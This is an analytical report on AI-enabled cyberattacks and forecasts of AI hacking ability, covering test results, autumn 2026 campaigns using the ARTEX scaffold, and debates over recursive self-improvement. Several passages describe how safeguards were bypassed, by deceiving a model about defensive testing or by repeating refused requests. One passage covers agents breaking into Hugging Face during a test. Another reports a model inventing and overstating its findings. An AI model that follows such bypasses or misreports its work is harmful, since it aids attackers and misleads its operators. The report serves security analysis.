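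The main weakness in Haigh's extrapolation is the assumption that open-weight developers can repeat the latest advances at all. AISI warned that its measured lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Matching Astra would require a further jump, which makes the extrapolation longer. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability, according to AISI's *Blog*. Any lag would lead to this result, so it doesn't count against Haigh.

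Mythos Preview allows an earlier test of the same reasoning. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. As of late October, AISI's blog listed no evaluation showing that one had. If none has matched it by early 2027, Haigh's forecast will seem much less likely to come true.

The timing matters because open-weight models are much cheaper to run than the closed models they match and have safeguards that users can easily bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If Haigh is right, restrictions on Astra will have given defenders a head start of between a few months and a little over a year.

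*Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes forecasts for dates that have not arrived. Extrapolating from growth in compute and improvements in training methods, he expected AI systems that could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of the decade. He thought superintelligent systems could hack any undefended military, election or television system. He gave no timetable for lesser hacking abilities, so GPT-6 Astra's results can't confirm or refute his forecast about hacking.

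The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) was more specific. In early 2027, its fictional laboratory has a model that is only slightly worse at hacking than the best people, and the laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. The scenario is based on extrapolated trends, simulation exercises, expert comments and experience of working at OpenAI.

The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-6 Astra already fits that description. Few people could have written its exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. But it solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, and a model close to the best human hackers should have solved some of them. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models. On the public evidence, hacking ability at the end of 2026 is close to the scenario's schedule or a little behind it.

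Progress close to the schedule in *AI 2027* would still be faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. They have since explained that they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI when they wrote the scenario, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said at the end of November 2026 that frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. They have advanced much faster than AISI predicted for Zero Energy, but not obviously faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

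Dario Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet is the next to reach its date, between March and September 2027. The forecast is about capability, so it could be right even if no takeover happens, either because nobody released such a swarm or because safeguards worked. Evaluators could test it better by measuring how many different networks a group of agents can take over without help.

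In its latest outlook, from November 2026, the NCSC judges AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure likely by 2028, which on its scale means a 55% to 75% chance. Whether the forecast comes true will depend heavily on what counts as an AI attack. The Jakarta Post reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, so an attack might soon meet a loose definition, perhaps because an intruder used a model only to write a convincing email. A strict definition, in which the model chose the route and carried out most of the attack, would make the forecast much more informative, but investigators would need the attacker's records or the model provider's logs to apply it.

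## From test results to attacks on real targets

The term "AI attack" covers both AI-assisted and autonomous attacks. In an AI-assisted attack, people direct the operation and a model does part of the work, sometimes most of it. In an autonomous attack, people do no more than set the goal. AISI's tests on simulated networks measure autonomous ability, but almost all known attacks on real targets have been AI-assisted. Test scores and incidents are therefore not directly comparable. The incidents are still the best evidence on the fourth premise, that hacking ability shown in tests carries over to real targets at scale.

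### Cases before autumn 2026

Anthropic disclosed the first well-documented case in November 2025, two months after detecting it. It named the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the group built a scaffold around Anthropic's coding agent and convinced the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The group then used the model against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

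If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. Independent analysts noted that the group's tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that only the way the group combined them and the volume of attacks were new. The percentage is hard to interpret, because people could still make the hardest decisions when a model issues 90% of the commands. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate without Anthropic's records.

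According to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, Google reported in May 2026 that it had found criminals preparing to attack many targets with a zero-day exploit. Google had high confidence that the criminals had developed the exploit with AI assistance. This is evidence that criminals use AI for more than repeating known attacks. However, "AI assistance" could mean that a model found the flaw and wrote the exploit, or only that it tidied up a skilled programmer's code.

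The clearest autonomous attack on a real company occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the company's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", because people chose to reduce the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Their objection is about blame and doesn't weaken the evidence of what the models could do.

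The Hugging Face attack shows that skills measured in simulations can work against at least one real company. It is weaker evidence of what criminals can do, because they would have needed access to OpenAI's strongest models with reduced safeguards. Rohit Nambiar, a threat researcher at Google, sees no evidence so far of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. This is consistent with the Hugging Face case if he meant hacking by criminals and states.

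### The attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026, a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an open-source scaffold for penetration testing that works with whichever model the user connects. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers have used it since at least August. The developer withdrew the code in October because of this misuse, but copies still circulate.

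The security company CrowdStrike has documented the largest ARTEX campaign. A Chinese-linked spying group that it calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The model decided which commands to run and chose most of the steps, but the campaign was AI-assisted because a person picked the targets, set the goals and gave instructions along the way.

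CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations, but the company told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger number includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, so the success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to about 70%. The number of targets attacked is much better established than the number breached, and it shows how far a few people can extend their reach. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that manual hacking typically involved up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Some of that difference is probably waste, since a model may try many things that an expert would skip.

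Another campaign comes closer to large-scale hacking by someone without a team. Between late September and early October, an attacker stole data from several South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China. According to the FBI, the theft affected about 67,000 people. A skilled person might have done the same without AI, though more slowly.

Reports of these attacks can also exaggerate the damage. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that attackers who compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service had gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure counts environments the attackers tried to sign in to, not confirmed breaches.

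Three attacks on governments drew the most attention. The main accounts are Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026); LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, on the attack against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP); and Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

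| Target | Dates in 2026 | Known effect | Stated reason for suspecting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Detected 22 October, public confirmation 19 November | Several applications offline | The investigation pointed to a publicly available AI tool |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Disruption from 26 November, public link to AI on 30 November | Pension and benefit websites offline | The "speed and nature" of the activity |
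| Canadian government | Breach discovered 25 November, disclosed 30 November | Breach of an export permit system, offline until 28 November | Officials' assessment, with no technical details |

The evidence of AI use is strongest in the Commission's case. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the use of AI after an investigation, and Politico reported that CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions, had detected ARTEX. The British evidence is weaker because conventional automated tools are fast too. IBTimes UK cautions that the government's statement is not a completed forensic finding. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), Canada said only that the activity "appears" to involve AI tools, and its statement did not link it to the European or British attacks. The Commission, Britain and Canada have not named the attackers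 or published how much of the work a model did.

The damage is also unclear. Regnier said there was no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which leaves open whether attackers took some employees' data. Outlook India's *AI Used In Cyberattack On European Commission, EU Confirms* cites a Politico report that the attack might have exposed large amounts of personal data. The DWP had found no evidence of lost customer data by the end of November. In all three cases, officials took systems offline to protect them, so the outages are a poor measure of what the attackers achieved.

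By November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such attack scaffolds in federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October, though the count may have risen partly because investigators had learned what to look for. Together, the incidents are good evidence that a few people with AI tools can attack many real organisations, but almost no evidence that a model working alone can defeat a well-defended one.

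### What a real campaign needs beyond the test

AISI's simulated networks mostly leave out the first stage of an attack, gaining access to the target. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's annual report for 2026, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service. More inference compute helps attackers at this stage, because agents can search many systems for a weak one. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals.

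But people still provided the initial access in some of the attacks. In November, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which the attackers broke in manually. They later installed an agent, which took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts for the whole network. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the operator took authentication keys from an old leak and gave them to the agents, which could not have obtained them with any amount of computing.

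More compute seems to help least with staying unnoticed. Irregular found almost no gain in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy. An agent that makes more attempts also leaves more traces. Speed partly makes up for this, because some ARTEX intrusions went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. Noise also helps defenders only if they are monitoring for it. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI tested models against a copy of its own research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one identified some of it.

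Attackers also have to get past safeguards. GTG-1002's operators did so by lying about their purpose. The FBI found that cheap DeepSeek models dominated the attackers' ARTEX installations, partly because they showed no visible safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. According to The Decoder, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but would do it if asked again, so a little extra inference compute was enough to overcome the refusal. Repeating a request is less effective against a closed model whose provider can monitor users and close their accounts, although the South Korean attacker did use Anthropic's Claude for part of the work.

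A campaign also needs infrastructure, including servers, accounts and access to models. Between October and November, Amazon used decoy systems to record agents searching for the keys customers use to pay for commercial AI models. The attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches. If this works well, the number of attacks no longer depends on the attackers' own budget, but Amazon could not verify the agents' claimed results outside its decoys. More compute also doesn't make attackers more careful. The hacker who targeted South Korean banks left records of his AI sessions in publicly readable folders, and CrowdStrike linked all the attacks to one internet address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026).

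Attackers' choice of victims matters less when attempts are cheap. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, agrees with Irregular that less valuable targets can no longer rely on a shortage of attackers for protection. Human choice of targets still matters when the goal is to obtain particular secrets, as with the foreign ministries and semiconductor companies on Vapor Panda's list.

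Evidence is scarcest on how attackers profit from access. The South Korean attacker asked Claude to help him find groups on Telegram that might buy the stolen data. Finding such a group is easier than getting paid. A criminal who breaks into a thousand companies may still have to negotiate with each one, collect the money and hide where it came from, and AI makes only some of that work easier. Income could therefore grow more slowly than the number of break-ins. This limit doesn't apply to spies, who want the information itself, or to attackers who only want to cause disruption.

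### How ability spreads, and what an attempt costs

RUSI noted in September 2026 that most documented misuse had involved closed models. Two months later, the FBI found mainly DeepSeek models in ARTEX installations. Criminals may have switched to open-weight models, but the earlier record was probably also biased toward closed ones. A company that runs a closed model can search its own records for misuse and publish what it finds, but the developer of an open-weight model has no records of its use on private machines.

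AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of about four months. On simulated networks, the lag was about seven months. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker because it is based on fewer scenarios, but the long operations in those scenarios resemble a real intrusion more closely than the short tasks do.

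The models differed more in cost than in ability. An attempt with 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones", so an attacker might make 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus and never take over the network. AISI made a fairer comparison using short tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 could solve reliably. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 about $12.50, roughly 45 times as much.

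Real intrusions can use far more tokens. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the average rates in AISI's network tests, that many would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or about $1,200 with Opus. These estimates are rough because prices depend on how much the model writes and how much of its input it has processed before. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have cut its costs further by running models on its own machines. Either price is small for a state, but the difference would matter to a criminal attacking thousands of small businesses.

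Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how uneven the lag is. AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model's 24%. But it never achieved full code execution (making the target run whatever commands the attacker chooses), so its score must have come entirely from partial progress. The best closed models achieved full code execution on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

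On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so on this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind the closed models. It may have been further behind in writing difficult exploits. AISI and CAISI ran the closed models without their system-level safeguards.

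Kimi K3's weakness at exploits offers little protection against the attacks seen so far. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC found that the attack scaffolds mostly used easy weaknesses, such as default or leaked passwords and misconfigured systems, which don't require a browser exploit. A cheap model with plenty of inference compute is good enough for this kind of attack, and the largest training runs matter to it mainly because open-weight developers may reach the same level months later. The best closed models still had a large advantage in July for attacks on well-maintained software.

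### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. AISI spent two weeks testing its research platform this way and less than £1,000 on tokens. Having a model read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it also took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to work out which reports were real. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that another part of the system already prevented.

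The models were more useful when they could test their ideas against the running system. One model found a five-step route from an ordinary researcher's account to other users' data for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI then fixed the flaw, which was relatively easy because it had built the platform and could change it. A hospital that finds a flaw in a supplier's equipment has to wait for the supplier to provide an update, and may then have to take the equipment out of use to install it.

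Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike observed on publicly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of release. The percentage leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, so it doesn't show what share of all new flaws are attacked within two days. CrowdStrike says this pattern predates the use of frontier AI to find flaws. AI is therefore likely to worsen an existing problem by speeding up attackers and increasing the number of flaws that defenders have to fix at once.

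Fixing flaws in a hurry is risky. Outlook India reports that technology experts blamed rushed fixes for outages in banking and Microsoft applications, and for a several-hour halt to American flights. A defender's agent can cause the damage it was supposed to prevent, for example by breaking the payroll system, while an attacker faces no consequences if their agent breaks a system. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He expects automated defence to struggle to keep up with automated attack unless organisations first work out which actions are safe to automate.

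### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Irregular argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders because attackers can concentrate on the weakest point, while defenders have to protect everything. Defenders also have to investigate every alarm, including those from failed attacks. Roth reaches a similar conclusion from experience in security. He says an alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to shut down an important system can still take an hour.

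CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* is more optimistic, arguing that defenders can gain "real ground" if they use AI systematically in the software they write, the products they buy and their monitoring. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says organisations can still detect and stop these attacks if they can see what is happening on their systems and monitor them around the clock. CrowdStrike sells such monitoring, and Irregular sells security testing to AI laboratories, so both companies have a commercial interest in their views.

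An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a company has 200 systems connected to the internet, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw. An attacker who has time to examine only ten has about a 10% chance of finding a way in. With agents that can examine all 200, the chance rises to 87%. If the company uses the same models to remove nine-tenths of its flaws, the chance falls to 18%. Defensive use of AI greatly reduces the company's risk, but the attacker still has a better chance than before either side had AI.

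The company could get the same reduction by disconnecting 180 of the 200 systems without fixing a single flaw. This is essentially Roth's advice, which he calls "defensive minimalism". Following it requires no advanced model, but someone has to decide which services the organisation can do without. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also considers organisational problems the hardest for defenders. It points to slow approvals, response teams built to handle one incident at a time, and purchasing rules that stop an organisation from adopting a new defence within a few weeks.

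The NCSC expects AI mostly to scale up existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack, according to ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*. The autumn attacks fit this well. Woodward and Rogoyski go further and conclude that AI does not yet give attackers access to organisations that have their basic security in order. That fairly describes the campaigns they studied, but the zero-day Google reported and the flaw OpenAI's agents found at Hugging Face are reasons to doubt it will hold for long. The NCSC itself thinks the most significant development will probably come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws, and basic precautions help much less against flaws that defenders don't know about.

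The balance between attackers and defenders will probably vary by organisation for some time. A large software company can run the best available models on its code before release, and each fix protects all its future customers. A small organisation with old equipment and nobody watching for intruders gains little from better tools because it has no staff to use them, while attacks on it become easier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who expect attackers to have the advantage until defenders deploy AI on a similar scale. For organisations that can't replace old systems or hire security staff, that advantage could last for years.

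## Why experts disagree about the speed

People who disagree about the speed often start from the same measurements, such as AISI's 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. A 40-hour task, a working week for one expert, is 150 times as long, or about 7.2 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, as AISI first estimated, a model will reach 80% reliability on 40-hour tasks in mid-2030. AISI's revised figure of 4.7 months gives mid-2028. METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of about four months when they include Claude Mythos Preview, which gives early 2028.

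Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overtook all three projections within months. Even doubling every four months, the best models should have reached only 54 minutes by the end of April 2026 and two hours in September. AISI later put the best models of that spring at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and at 14 hours with 50 million. Restarting the projection from those figures gives very different dates for when models will reach 40-hour tasks.

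| Doubling time | From 16 minutes, September 2025 | From 2 hours, April 2026 | From 14 hours, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | July 2030 | March 2029 | May 2027 |
| 4.7 months | July 2028 | January 2028 | December 2026 |
| 4 months | February 2028 | October 2027 | about November 2026 |

The token budget moves the date by about a year or more, whichever doubling time is used. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so the suite cannot show which date is right. Week-long tasks may also be hard in ways that day-long tasks are not, for example because an early mistake can waste several days. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular level of ability.

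### One jump or a faster trend

In May 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the alarm over AI progress misplaced. According to a summary by ClawdBytes (2026), he argued that Mythos Preview followed the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, and that exponential curves always flatten eventually. He also attributes much of the improvement to symbolic tools, which are conventional programs that follow explicit rules, rather than to larger models.

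His point about the index is compatible with AISI's results. A model can have ordinary general ability for its release date and still be exceptional at hacking, perhaps because its developer gave it more security training, and such a gain might not recur. The point about tools affects how much of the improvement to attribute to compute, but attackers can use the tools too. The claim that growth will flatten is probably true, but it doesn't include a date.

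AISI said in December that it saw no sign of a slowdown, but the accompanying results covered one simulated network and one company's models, so the statement is weak evidence of a general trend. METR's November review of Anthropic is better evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

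In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could suggest a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Marcus's claim about the trend was reasonable in May but is weaker now. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

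Some sceptics distrust the developers' figures altogether. *against credulous ai hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that model releases and their documentation should be read as advertising aimed at customers and investors, and applies this to Anthropic's claims about Mythos and software flaws. This is a good reason to prefer outside tests, but AISI and Irregular ran their own and also found large gains.

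New measurements could resolve much of this disagreement. If capability jumped once in spring 2026 and then resumed growing at its old rate, the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, should have an 80% horizon of about six and a half hours by the end of 2026. If the growth rate has doubled, the horizon should be about 21 hours, and AISI would need longer tasks to measure it.

### Human hours, and attackers who can retry

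All these dates depend on the assumption that the time a person needs for a task is a good measure of how difficult it is for a model. AISI defends the measure as more objective than the alternatives, but admits that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, while they easily complete others that people find hard.

An hour of one kind of work may not be equivalent to an hour of another. Peters found a six-minute horizon for hacking, about a tenth of what METR had found on software tasks, though his use of elite teams' times probably explains part of the gap.

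In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam points to a larger gap. In OpenAI's records of its own research, its models completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human help. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. METR had put Mythos Preview at three hours on coding tasks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a gain of five points on its index roughly doubles METR's horizon, and Naam uses it to calculate a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times OpenAI's figure.

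He concedes that the two sets of tasks differ. OpenAI's figure may also understate what the models can do alone, since a busy researcher may step in before a model has time to correct itself. If attacks on real companies were harder than test tasks by the same factor of 16, models would need four more doublings to reach a given level of reliability. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would delay every date by about a year and a half.

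Experts also disagree about the success threshold. Marcus considers 50% a low bar that does not show reliable performance, according to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*. That objection is fair for someone who wants to hand work to a model without checking it, but an attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

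The effect on the dates can be large. Suppose a model's success rate falls with task length so that its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. On the same curve, its 10% horizon is about 35 times its 80% horizon, or roughly five doublings. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an attacker who can make 22 attempts could do a given task about two years before a model does it with 80% reliability.

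This is close to the best case for the attacker, because it assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to the failures. Evaluators could measure how much retrying helps by giving a model dozens of attempts at each task it usually fails. If it eventually solved most of them, Marcus's objection would barely apply to attacks that someone can rehearse in private. If it failed the same tasks every time, the 80% horizon would be the better guide to what attackers can do.

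### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts differ most over a feedback loop in which AI models help build better models. Dario Amodei claims this loop has begun, which is part of his case for slowing progress. The strongest outside evidence comes from METR, whose researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

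METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Most of the help came from models assisting human researchers. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

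If hacking ability sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to under 2.5 months. Starting from two-hour tasks in April 2026, models would then reach 40-hour tasks around March 2027 instead of January 2028. They would get there in August 2027 at the low end of METR's range, a factor of 1.3, and in November 2026 at the high end, a factor of 3. These dates may be too early, because the two-hour starting point probably already includes some of the speed-up.

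The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. Eli Lifland, a member quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 below 50%.

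The group calls METR's report the biggest influence on its new forecasts, but outsiders cannot check much of that report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing it could have shown others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

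Naam expects very rapid progress but no explosion soon, because he thinks the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition as a product of three quantities:

F = r × u × c

- F is the strength of the feedback loop.
- r is the percentage by which algorithms improve in the long run for each 1% increase in research effort. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
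- u is the proportion by which one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity.
- c is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5.

If F is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. That requires u to be above about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate u at 9%, which makes F about 0.56. They base this on a fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported over a period in which the company's models rose 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that u is rising.

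A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If people and compute keep growing at a steady rate, the same equations imply that progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − F) times as fast as it would be without the loop, or about 2.3 times as fast when F is 0.56. METR's finding of a doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that does not sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. In that model, self-amplification can also begin before any acceleration is visible.

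The gap between Naam's estimate and Cunningham and colleagues' may come largely from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. Naam puts the loop at "five to ten times" too weak, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it is too weak by a factor of less than two. In the latter's formula, Naam's range corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so Naam's figure is plausible if Anthropic's engineers overestimated their gains.

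It is also uncertain whether something will block the loop. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, but further progress on that part barely reduces it. Research also needs compute for experiments, and some new algorithms help only in very large training runs. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each advance in AI has cost more research money than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly because persistence uncovered many easy gains. METR saw no major obstacle for the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the review and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

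A narrow version of the loop might be enough to speed up hacking. Cunningham and colleagues consider acceleration more likely in work where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Naam also expects "narrow superintelligence" in such fields. Finding and exploiting software flaws largely fits this description, so it could speed up even without a general explosion. Staying unnoticed in a company's network fits it much less well.

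Naam should change his mind if OpenAI's models began to complete research tasks of several hours, rather than 15 minutes, without help. Lifland should change his if Anthropic's index fell back to its old rate while its researchers kept using stronger models. The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial that gave researchers models of different ability and measured how much more they achieved with the better ones.

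### Whether harm waits for adoption

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, doubts that the debate should focus on the intelligence explosion. His doubt is reasonable in the case of hacking, because a model can do damage long before it can run AI research. When that damage occurs depends partly on how quickly people put new abilities to use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations have to change how they work before a new technology has much effect. They therefore expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a laboratory can put its hacking model to work at once.

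Part of the argument for a slower pace is that real attacks face barriers that tests do not, such as safeguards and security teams, though Mathur doubts they would stop an attack. Security specialists also differ in emphasis. Google's Rohit Nambiar has seen no fully autonomous hacking so far, while Peter Haigh of the NCSC says his advice to organisations is not new but the urgency is, according to Engadget.

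Criminals and spies face fewer of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They need no regulator's approval, and a failed experiment on someone else's network does them little harm. The ARTEX attacks began within about a month of the scaffold's release, which shows that attackers can adopt a tool quickly, but not that they can quickly learn to defeat a well-defended company.

Slow adoption can also increase the harm, because an organisation that delays replacing an old system stays exposed to attack for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of how AI will change ordinary businesses than as a reason to expect few attacks on them.

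The release of an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would provide a test, because investigators could measure how long that level of ability took to appear in real attacks. If largely autonomous break-ins at well-defended organisations followed within weeks, capability would look like the main limit. If a year passed with only the familiar attacks on weak passwords and neglected systems, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be much more convincing for hacking.
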